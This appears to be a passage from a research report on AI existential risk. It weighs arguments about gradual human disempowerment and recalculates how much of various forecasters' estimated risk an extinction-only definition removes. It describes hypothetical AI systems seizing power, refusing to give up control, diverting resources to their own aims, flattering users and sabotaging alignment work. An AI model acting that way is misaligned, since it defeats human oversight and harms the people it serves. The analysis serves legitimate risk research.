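A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse. A government that depends on taxes also has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Rentier states, which get most of their money from oil or other resources rather than taxes, tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government funded by AI profits would be in a similar position, and might also have automated police. The precedent isn't decisive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and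 has remained one.

Cultures also depend on people, because a set of beliefs that stopped its followers from working or surviving would usually die out with them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and pass ideas among themselves, a culture could become hostile to human life without damaging the economy that supports it. Davidson, who is sceptical of much of the argument, thinks this is a great point.

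AI could also follow existing bad incentives more effectively. A company that profits from an addictive product would get better at making it addictive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues are, if anything, too generous about how well institutions work today. In his view, institutions often do a terrible job, but people get by because modern economies produce such a large surplus. He expects fierce competition between AI systems to remove that surplus.

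People can normally use one system to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that will regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections can leave people more dependent on the system that makes them. Suppose wages disappear and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People have money, but they depend on a state that doesn't need them and that the companies can lobby. If the state stops serving them, they lose the income too.

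The gradual route deserves a high probability only if every step in the argument is likely to hold. AI must replace nearly all human work, people's formal powers must fail to protect them, the other systems must fail to compensate, and the loss must be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to believe each step, but the probability they quote, 50%, is Critch's. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences, published a version of the argument as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Position papers argue for a view, so publication suggests that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but it doesn't make any of the steps more certain.

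### Harms that build up until something breaks

A gradual route can also end in sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

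Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake media have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. None of these harms looks capable of destroying civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

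In the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy and the state could work extremely well but no longer for people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's story they become fragile and then fail. That collapse doesn't require AI to outperform people at everything, and humans could launch the final attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a much weaker reason to think that survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19. Her case that a collapse would be permanent is the least developed part of her argument, and she leaves estimating probabilities to other work.

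Still, leaving such routes out of a model can make its estimate too low, because a forecaster who adds up the risk from a list of mechanisms gives no probability to any that are missing. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of humanity's chances, arguing that the model would have to become more complicated to cover all the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

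### Would the people who own AI lose control of it?

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but he doesn't think all of them would lose their economic power, because some would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push the wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own property, since a person can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If humans had most of the money, they would decide which films, books and ideas were worth paying for, even if AI produced them all.

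Davidson has similar doubts about the state. He finds it hard to see how the gradual route would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of the AI companies. If a few dozen people controlled the leading governments and AI companies, and their researchers had solved alignment, they could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser whether they were about to lose control. They would also be few enough to negotiate, and would deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

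David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses history to answer the argument about ownership. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth that followed. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. These cases show that formal ownership and authority can lose much of their value without anyone confiscating them. But the wealth and power went to other humans, so the cases fit Davidson's prediction of a new elite at least as well as they fit the disempowerment of everybody.

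In an online discussion, one of the paper's writers tried a different comparison, in which monkeys own a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but the other humans in the city care only about their own growth and security. Governments tax the land and companies keep bidding for it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

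The analogy shows how people could lose their wealth while honest agents worked on their behalf. However, it assumes that some of the humans aren't working for any monkey. If every AI in the economy worked for a human owner, the rent would go to other humans, causing extreme inequality among people. Proponents therefore need to explain how AI comes to run a large part of the economy for its own ends.

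Mowshowitz's explanation is competition. He argues that the most effective way to pursue a goal will be to give an AI the goal and some resources and then leave it alone. People who insist on approving its decisions will lose to people who don't. Eventually, owners will no longer understand what their AI systems are doing or be able to direct them usefully. This plausibly explains how people would lose day-to-day control, but it doesn't fully explain permanent disempowerment, since an owner who can still take money out of the business or close it has kept an important power.

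The co-author who described the monkeys said the uncertainty that mattered most to them was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race that human diplomats couldn't. Or they might rush to commit themselves to threats, while the side with the weaker diplomats refused every deal for fear of being tricked. Past diplomacy is a poor guide to which would happen, because no negotiators have ever been so capable.

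Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he doubted. In his scenario there are about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' products, and several rival blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they spend some of the resources they control on aims of their own. Customers tolerate this because the systems are so useful, and then adopt beliefs that justify it. Most people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that are truthful about the problem. Countries can't agree to stop because they would need AI to inspect one another's systems, and they don't trust the AI inspectors. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of their output to their own purposes.

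He found this more convincing than he had expected, and thought a version in which the technical problem of alignment was solved was coherent too. He still doubted that culture would change so drastically, because radical changes often happen as older generations die, and he expected people in such a future to live very long lives.

Even if Davidson is right, much of the probability belongs in another category and still counts toward the total risk of existential catastrophe. He accepts that the same pressures could disempower most people while a few owners stay in control, without anybody planning a coup. That outcome isn't gradual disempowerment in the strict sense, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and bad enough.

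### Could people respond in time?

Davidson also argues that a slow problem is easier to deal with than a fast one. People can watch it develop, learn how it works and use powerful AI to help solve it. They also share a reason to act if they are all losing out. A takeover or a coup might be over before anyone could respond, and those responsible would fight back.

He adds that the alignment problem may not stay partly solved for long. In the scenario he finds most distinctive, AI systems are aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to represent people faithfully. During the years of decline, people could have millions of these systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. Fairly well-aligned systems would probably make progress, and the improved systems would make more. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, but then the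 main danger would be an ordinary takeover.

The middle state could last if alignment gets harder as AI systems take on more complex work. Davidson suggests it might become very hard even to work out what people would want if they fully understood the situation. The cultural changes that cause the decline could also lead people to spend less on fixing it.

Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic about a late response. He doubts that people who can't agree to pause AI development would agree to limit its use, when any company or country that held back would be at a disadvantage. Some steps would also be hard to reverse, such as releasing very powerful systems to everyone. But he thinks that if people had truly aligned a superintelligence, they could reasonably hope to prevent gradual disempowerment by asking it how. He considers this a much better plan than asking AI systems of doubtful loyalty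 to solve alignment. The chance that it would work is a reason not to treat the slow route as certain merely because nobody has a solution yet.

The argument depends heavily on how long a "gradual" catastrophe would take. When Benjamin Todd summarised the paper, he suggested that the process might take 5–10 years, and Mowshowitz replied that the point of no return could easily come sooner. Davidson's objection is much stronger for a decline that takes fifty years than for one that takes five, because people have to recognise the problem while they still have enough leverage to do something about it. Workers, for example, lose the leverage of a strike once nobody needs their work.

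### Is handing over control a loss?

Some people expect humans to hand most decisions to AI and think this could be good. Davidson points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Well-aligned AI could run institutions better and give people more of what they want, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. He compares insisting that humans make the decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

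A reader of Mowshowitz's review thought that AI would solve gradual disempowerment if it worked as an extension of its user rather than as an independent agent. The reader compared such AI to prosthetic legs rather than a sedan chair, because someone with prosthetic legs is still doing the walking. Ryan Greenblatt agreed, but noted that "Gradual Disempowerment" takes a different view. The co-author who described the monkeys confirmed this, saying that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve the collective problems.

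Sienicki and Sienicki offer a test that applies to both kinds of system. Delegating work to AI, however much, doesn't disempower people as long as they can still challenge the AI's decisions, change its objectives and revise the arrangement. Under this test, a government that follows AI advice on nearly everything still has control if it could reject the advice and survive, but has very little if rejecting the advice would make it collapse, even if ministers sign every order.

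The test doesn't settle whether the loss is a catastrophe. People might knowingly and permanently give up control to an AI that then treats them well. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement. Mowshowitz accepts that handing the future to AI needn't mean doom, but he hasn't yet seen a plan for it with much chance of avoiding human extinction. One of his readers could imagine an "okayish" future in which people lived like housecats, mostly cared for by far more powerful beings. Another argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire seized the Earth and killed almost everyone outside his own circle, an idea that a third reader found disgusting.

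### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Jedlička published a critique based on sociology and the history of technology. He argues that the gradual scenarios lack social mechanisms, meaning the recurring ways people interpret a new technology, organise around it and change its course. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop serving people, but Jedlička says that they and Kasirzadeh leave out how people would react. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse while the public mostly looks on.

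History suggests people would react. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising, and that Hollywood's writers have gone on strike over AI. Countries would also respond differently, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. A single smooth, worldwide decline therefore seems unlikely to him.

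He also argues that expectations can change events before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls an abrupt change of this kind a "social singularity". People who believe that superintelligence is close might force governments to restrict it, or start a conflict that redirects its development, and either could prevent the breakthrough they expected.

Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios include too little about resistance. This is a good reason to lower the probability of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to lower the probability of permanent disempowerment by any slow route. Many different paths could lead to disempowerment, even if each detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end there. He gives no probabilities and says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

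His historical examples are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Workers later won better conditions partly because factories and armies needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of power. A movement would have a much better chance if it acted early, while employers and governments still depended on people.

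Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes would even contribute to the decline. People may grow attached to AI companions, and those whose incomes depend on AI could become a powerful group of "AI-loyalists". A failed uprising could strengthen the people in power for decades. Rivalry between countries might slow the spread of AI in some places, but it would also give governments a reason to automate their armies and economies faster.

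Differences between countries are probably his best argument against a high probability. For humanity to be permanently disempowered, people would have to lose control everywhere. A region that kept humans in charge could preserve an alternative, unless its competitors overwhelmed it. Poorer countries often keep their independence for a long time, but they might lose it if AI made the gap in military power as wide as the gap in wealth.

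### How an early takeover hides the slow route

Forecasters may also give the gradual route a low probability because they expect AI systems to seize power first. Mowshowitz describes two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI, prevent catastrophic misuse and avoid related disasters. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to keep competition from gradually handing everything to AI. He thinks humanity may well lose in Phase 1, but that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome if it gets through.

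Two forecasters can give gradual disempowerment the same probability and still disagree about how dangerous the gradual route is. For example, one forecaster might give an 80% chance of losing in Phase 1 and a 70% chance of losing in Phase 2 after surviving Phase 1, while another gives 20% and 17.5%. Both put gradual disempowerment at 14% (20% × 70% and 80% × 17.5%), but only the first thinks humanity would probably lose in Phase 2 if it survived Phase 1. If new research made AI much easier to align, the first forecaster's 14% could rise a great deal because humanity would be more likely to reach Phase 2, even though their total risk would fall.

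Greenblatt's low estimate for the gradual route seems to come more from doubt that it would happen than from a belief that a takeover would happen first. In an online discussion, he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, which leaves 60% for everything else. He said he doesn't currently expect AI systems to displace humans in those remaining futures, except as successors that people have chosen. He accepts that it could happen, but doesn't think it likely enough to change much about how he describes the risk. A forecaster who shared his takeover estimate but found Mowshowitz's second phase convincing could give the gradual route well over 30%.

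The phases can overlap. A reader who otherwise liked Mowshowitz's account warned that the pressures of Phase 2 already make Phase 1 harder, for example when people rush to build AI because they want their own country to win. Part of the risk that forecasters assign to a sudden takeover may therefore come from institutions that have already begun to drift. The order could also reverse. If AI systems gained control of the economy and the state before any of them wanted to seize power, they might already have most of the power they could seize.

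### Counting each future once

Suppose companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI for twenty years, and the AI systems then refuse to give up control. One forecaster might call this gradual disempowerment because people had lost nearly all their influence before the refusal, while another might call it a takeover because the AI systems refused. If a survey has a separate question for each route, the same person could count this scenario in both answers.

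Published classifications don't solve the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with small disruptions leading up to a critical event. But its example is gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, and that decline needs no critical event. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so a forecaster who followed him closely might not count a slow decline, or might count only the moment it became irreversible.

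Greenblatt counts it as a takeover if AI systems gain most of their resources by illegitimate means, even if they do so slowly and without violence. A carefully planned capture of governments would qualify if citizens and leaders would strongly object once they understood it, but a peaceful buyout would not. He would therefore count a slow, secret capture of the state as a takeover, while many other people would call it gradual.

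Another participant in the discussion objected that far more capable AI systems could manipulate any test based on process, following every rule about property and consent while still leaving people with almost nothing. This person preferred to judge outcomes by what humans end up with, and set a very high threshold of roughly one star per person. They put extinction at 15–30% and thought that perhaps 90% of the remaining futures would be permanent disempowerment, or 63–77% of all futures. Their test ignores how people lost control, so that figure combines the gradual route with takeovers that leave survivors.

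A third participant thought such an outcome was unlikely because AI systems would have to care enough about people to spare them, but not enough to give them a fair share of the universe. This participant expected either extinction or something close to utopia, and wouldn't have minded much if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes, provided that humans flourished in the rest. So the participants disagreed about how large a share humans need as well as about what AI will do.

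Sienicki and Sienicki avoid counting anything twice by dividing existential outcomes according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI also occurs:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with such a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

They calculate the first part by multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by the chance that a permanent bad ending follows. If the catastrophe had a 25% chance of happening, and humanity had a 40% chance of avoiding all such endings afterwards, the first part would be 25% × 60% = 15%. Gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe belongs in the second part. A future can't be in both parts, though the same causes, such as competition between companies, may contribute to each.

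This split doesn't separate sudden from gradual routes, because a bloodless coup involves no such catastrophe and Kasirzadeh's slow build-up ends in one. Separating the routes requires also asking whether AI seizes power at any point. The invented percentages below add up to a 30% risk of existential catastrophe. For simplicity, they leave out disasters that humans cause deliberately.

| | AI seizes power at some point | AI never seizes power |
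|---|---|---|
| Civilisation-scale catastrophe | 10% (violent takeover) | 5% (harms build up until society collapses for good) |
| No such catastrophe | 6% (bloodless takeover) | 9% (slow and permanent loss of influence) |

Sienicki and Sienicki's method adds up the rows, giving 15% with a catastrophe and 15% without. Dividing by route adds up the columns, giving 16% for takeover and 14% for the slow routes. Suppose that in 4 of the 16 points for takeover, a long decline came first and made the takeover possible. A forecaster asked only about slow decline might reasonably include those 4 points and answer 18%. Adding that to the 16% for takeover would give 34% instead of 30%, because it counts the 4 points twice.

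## How much of the estimated risk each definition removes

Andrew Critch gives an 85% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An unnamed computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI lab gives an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment and a 25% chance of extinction. According to AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, both of the professor's forecasts run to 2100. Counting only extinction would remove about 70% of the professor's estimated risk and none of Critch's.

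Almost no forecasters publish the share of their estimated risk that a definition removes. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a narrow definition misses three quarters of takeover risk. The other shares below are this report's calculations from published figures.

The professor's forecasts of 25% for extinction and 85% for disempowerment add up to 110%, so at least 10 points of the extinction risk must also count as disempowerment. If all 25 points do, the total risk is 85%, and counting only extinction removes 71% of it. If only 10 do, the total is 100%, and counting only extinction removes 75%. The uncertainty about the overlap makes little difference here, but only because the forecasts are so high.

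### Christiano's 46 points

Christiano gave 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% to most people dying in that time. The 20 points include every extinction in those ten years, along with disasters that up to half of humanity survives. An extinction-only count can therefore keep at most 20 points:

1 − (20 ÷ 46) = 57%

This definition therefore removes at least 57% of the estimated risk. A collapse-based definition with a threshold of half the population dying also removes 57%, unless some of the other futures involve a breakdown of civilisation that kills fewer people.

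Of the 26 lost points, 11 come from takeovers that most people survive and 15 from damage without a takeover or mass death. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints his full list, including his examples of the second kind: people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Either kind of failure could be fast or slow, so the 26 points aren't an estimate of gradual disempowerment. Counting only mass death removes half of his takeover risk (11 of 22 points) and a bit over 60% of everything else (15 of 24).

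Counting only literal extinction probably removes more than 57% of the estimated risk. One reader of Christiano's post guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70% of the futures in which most people die. That would leave under 14 points and remove about 70% or more. Christiano had assumed that, without a takeover, extinction was about as likely as most people dying. If all 9 points for most people dying without a takeover are extinctions, and anywhere from none to all of the 11 points for deadly takeovers are too, then 9 to 20 points remain and 57–80% of the risk is removed.

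Christiano's estimates for deaths cover only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the 57% is a minimum only for deaths within that period. AIs that took over in the fifth year might kill most people in the fifteenth. If such later deaths added 3 percentage points, an extinction-only count could keep up to 23 of the 46 points and might remove only 50% of the estimated risk.

The total can also change. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objected that the list has no place for a long dictatorship that eventually ends, such as one immortal ruler holding all political power for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. Such futures would be terrible but not permanent, so if they made up 5 of Christiano's 15 points for other damage, his total would fall to 41 and the minimum share removed would fall to 51%.

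*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives a secondhand total of 55% for Christiano, which would raise the share to 64%. His own breakdown adds up to 46% (22 + 9 + 15), so 46% is the total to use.

### How much survives among people who expect takeover

Greenblatt thought the 2023 forecasting study's definition, which counted extinction and unrecoverable collapse, covered about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI takeover. In his later notes for Redwood Research, he put the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction at about 25%. His estimate for takeover is around 40%, so the study's definition and an extinction-only definition each leave about 10 percentage points and remove about 30, or 75% of the risk.

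Including collapse in the definition keeps no additional risk because the study counted only collapses that lasted at least a million years. One of Greenblatt's examples would be a collapse by almost any ordinary definition, but not by the study's. In it, AIs kill nearly everybody, leaving fewer than a million people alive, but freeze some of the others and later give humanity a moderate share of resources. A definition that counted the loss of half the population would include this future, so it would remove less than 75% of the takeover risk he estimates.

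The 75% could be too high for an extinction-only definition, since Greenblatt later revised some of his inputs. On one reading, the revised numbers imply that about a third of takeovers end in extinction, which would lower the share removed to two thirds. The 75% could also be too low, because it covers only takeover. Greenblatt also thought that other AI catastrophes, such as humanity going collectively insane or a permanent totalitarian regime, probably wouldn't cause an economic collapse or a tiny population. If he gave those catastrophes another 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and none of them ended in extinction, his total would be 50%, and an extinction-only definition would remove 80% of it.

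The commenter whose takeover estimate resembled Christiano's gave 24% to takeover and 31% to doom of any kind, with misuse making up the difference. They thought many people would live reasonable lives after about half of the takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Counting only extinction removes 35–52% of the 31 points, a smaller share than in Christiano's case, mainly because the commenter saw little risk of permanent damage without a takeover.

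However, the same commenter set aside another 33% for futures that didn't fit any of their categories. If a third of that probability belonged to existential catastrophes with survivors, the total would rise to 42% and the share removed to 52–64%. Most forecasters don't report how much probability they would put on outcomes they haven't thought of, but presumably many should.

Levin's estimates in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* imply a much smaller reduction. He gives 29% to extinction or a tiny zoo population, and 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%. If all 37 percentage points count as existential catastrophe, counting only extinction removes at least 22% of the risk. It would remove more if zoo populations made up many of the 29 points, or if some of the futures in which hardly anyone dies involved bloodless AI takeovers.

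The definition that lowers Greenblatt's risk estimate by 75% lowered the estimate of one concerned participant in the 2023 study by only 15%. The two disagree about what AIs would do with people after winning, and more careful definitions won't resolve that.

### Why Critch loses nothing

Both of Critch's routes, the early loss of control (35 points) and the gradual handover (50 points), end in human extinction. An extinction-only count therefore includes all 85 points, as does a collapse-based count with any threshold.

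Critch's gradual route ends this way because he expects a "machine economy" to flourish while a "human economy" languishes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the machine economy includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which can build and maintain machines. The human economy includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, which serve people. In an earlier story of his, AI systems provide free housing and luxury goods in the first year, and people depend on them completely by the second. The farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need then slowly run out because the machines have no use for them.

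A reader of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gave a reason to doubt that the process would end in human extinction. Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose that outcome. They would still have to agree that extinction was coming and on how to stop it, but AI could help with both. A slow handover would also give them years to use that help.

If this happened in half of the gradual futures, but too late for people to regain control, people would survive without power. Then 25 of the 85 percentage points would no longer count as extinction, and an extinction-only definition would remove 29% of the estimated risk. If it happened in all of the gradual futures, the definition would remove 59%. The zero therefore depends on how Critch thinks the gradual route ends, not on how likely he thinks that route is.

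Critch also didn't publish an estimate for bad futures that people survive, so an extinction-only count removes nothing from his published total. His remaining 15% is for humanity surviving, and some of those futures could still be permanently bad. If all of them were, a total that included them would be 100%, so an extinction-only count would remove at most 15%.

### Totals that nobody can divide

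The median attendee at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave 25% to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Nobody can calculate from that figure how much of the risk an extinction-only definition would remove, because extinction could account for anywhere from none to all of the 25%. One attendee put extinction below 10%. Counting only extinction would remove more than 60% of that person's estimate if their total was 25%, and more than 80% if it was 50%, but the published results don't link the comment to a total.

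The AI Impacts survey has the same problem with its median of 5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave to extinction by 2100, because the two come from different groups and the 5% question had no deadline. The two figures therefore don't show that counting only extinction would remove 40% of the risk.

David Duvenaud told Wiblin that the total risk by 2100 was 70–80%, without separating out extinction. His alternative answer, which assumes broader values than his own, was 5–10%, or 86–94% lower. This reduction is larger than the one from counting only extinction in Christiano's or Greenblatt's estimates, even though Duvenaud's forecast of who would be alive stays the same.

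Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want to eliminate humanity, and his second stage adds 24 percentage points for other permanent losses. If those AIs always succeed and the other losses never kill everyone, counting only extinction removes 24 of the 44 points, or 55%. This is a rough estimate because either assumption could be wrong. For instance, the other losses include engineered pandemics, and a bad enough one could leave no survivors.

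### When the deadlines don't match

A difference in deadlines can be mistaken for the effect of a narrower definition, as the exchange about Vitalik Buterin under Christiano's post shows. Buterin reportedly gave a 12% chance of doom at any time, and the listener who relayed his numbers gave 60%, but their figures for extinction (at least 9% and 10%, respectively) only covered the period up to 2050.

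Counting only extinction appears to remove at most 25% of Buterin's risk and 83% of the listener's. The 83% may be too high, because the listener's 10% leaves out extinction after 2050, which an extinction-only count should include. If the listener put another 20 points on extinction after 2050, the count would keep 30 of the 60 points and remove 50%. The other 33 percentage points of the apparent reduction would come from the date cutoff.

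When the extinction figure has the earlier deadline, the calculation gives only a maximum for the share removed. This maximum is still useful for Buterin, because later extinctions could only push his share further below 25%, but it is nearly useless for the listener, whose share could be anything from 0% to 83%.

The listener also compared Buterin with Christiano, and correctly noted that Christiano's figures imply at most a 43% chance of extinction, given doom. That ratio is sound because both numbers cover the same ten years. Converting it to "by 2050" is harder, because if people built powerful AI in 2045 and died out in 2054, the extinction would fall within Christiano's ten years but after 2050.

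A deadline can remove as much risk as a definition does. Critch expects the gradual route to kill the last people between 2040 and 2050. A question about extinction before 2040 would include the 28 points he gives to an early, fast extinction, and perhaps a few of the other 7 from the same route. It would leave out roughly 60–67% of his total, about the same share as counting only extinction removes from Christiano's. Someone who saw only his answer to that question might conclude that Critch wasn't worried about gradual disempowerment.

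Buck Shlegeris's numbers have a milder version of the problem because they cover different periods. He gives a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years and mostly accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover leads to extinction, but the 25% allows up to 300 years for everyone to die. Counting only extinction removes 75% of his estimated risk and leaves about 9%, which isn't comparable to Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" for AI killing all humans within the decade.

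### An illustrative model

Since so few people give every number that the calculation needs, a simple model helps to show which missing numbers matter most. It starts from the six options in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and gives each an equal sixth of the risk. This is close to the average answer in 2020, though hardly anyone's own. The survey didn't ask how often each scenario ends in extinction, so the following chances are assumptions:

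| Scenario | Share of the risk | Assumed chance that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Influence-seeking AI | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Measurable goals (the gradual scenario) | 1/6 | 0 |
| War | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Misuse | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Other | 1/6 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 for the two takeover scenarios is Greenblatt's estimate. The zero for the gradual scenario reflects the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay, in which people lose control but may well survive. The values for war, misuse and "other" are placeholders and don't affect the comparison between the gradual scenario and the takeovers.

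With these values, extinction makes up (5 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 6, or 20.8%, of the risk. Changing the gradual scenario from 0 to 1 reflects Critch's view that the slow route kills everyone. Changing both takeover scenarios from 0.25 to 1 reflects the view in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The last column applies each result to a total risk of 10%, the median in the same survey according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

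| Assumption | Share of risk kept | Share removed | Extinction risk, if the total is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20.8% | 79.2% | 2.1% |
| The gradual scenario always kills everyone | 37.5% | 62.5% | 3.8% |
| Both takeover scenarios always kill everyone | 45.8% | 54.2% | 4.6% |
| Both changes | 62.5% | 37.5% | 6.3% |

The takeover assumption changes the result by 25 percentage points, more than the gradual assumption, which changes it by about 17. This is partly because there are two takeover scenarios and only one gradual one. The gradual scenario has more effect than either takeover scenario alone (about 17 points compared with 12.5), because it starts from zero and so can change more.

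The order also depends on the equal shares. The gradual assumption matters more whenever a person gives the gradual scenario more than three quarters as much probability as all takeovers combined. The survey's mean answers don't meet that condition, because 18% is less than three quarters of 32%. Critch's answers do, at 50% against 35%, and so do those of at least one survey respondent, who gave 70% or more to measurable goals. For someone who gave exactly 70%, changing the assumption about how the gradual scenario ends would move the result by 70 points, and changing the one about how takeovers end would move it by no more than 22.5.

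The result also depends on the "other" option, which nobody described. It received a mean share of 25% in the real survey, so changing its chance of extinction from 0 to 1 would move the result by 25 points. The takeover assumption moves the result by about as much, 24 points, when the survey's mean shares replace the equal sixths. A researcher trying to improve the estimate could learn nearly as much by asking people what they meant by "other" as by settling whether a takeover would kill everyone.

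### The recounts side by side

The table includes three anonymous forecasters from online discussions or polls. The first is the commenter whose forecast resembled Christiano's. The second, a participant in a small poll, gave 15% to mass death and 60% to disempowerment without mass death, assuming somebody builds AGI. The third put extinction at 15–30% and thought that about 90% of the remaining futures would involve permanent disempowerment, for a total of 92–93%.

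The totals can't be ranked, even among the rows with both a total and an extinction estimate, because some cover only takeover, some cover every route, and the deadlines differ. The shares are somewhat easier to compare, since most come from dividing one of a person's estimates by another. A blank cell means the published figures don't support an estimate.

| Who | Total risk | Kept, extinction only | Kept, collapse-based (threshold) | Removed, extinction only | Removed, collapse-based |
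|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 46% | At most 20% | 20% (over half of people die) | At least 57% | 57% |
| Critch | 85% | 85% | 85% (any threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| Greenblatt, takeover only | About 40% | About 10% | About 10% (the 2023 study's) | 75% | 75% |
| Shlegeris, takeover within ten years | About 35% | About 9% | | 75% | |
| Professor interviewed by AI Impacts | 85–100% | 25% | | 71–75% | |
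| Commenter who resembled Christiano | 31% | 15–20% | | 35–52% | |
| Poll participant, if AGI is built | 75% | At most 15% | 15% (mass death, no number given) | At least 80% | 80% |
| Participant who put extinction at 15–30% | 92–93% | 15–30% | | 68–84% | |
| Levin | 37% | At most 29% | | At least 22% | |
| Alexander | 44% | About 20% | | About 55% | |
| Concerned participant in the 2023 study, takeover only | 65% | At most 55% | 55% (the study's) | At least 15% | 15% |
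| Buterin, by a listener's account | 12% | At least 9% | | At most 25% | |
| The listener | 60% | At least 10% | | At most 83% | |
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | | | | |
| Summit attendees, median | 25% | | | | |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | | | | |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, median | | 3% | 12% (a tenth of people die within five years) | | |
| Hubinger, within ten years | | Over 10% | | | |
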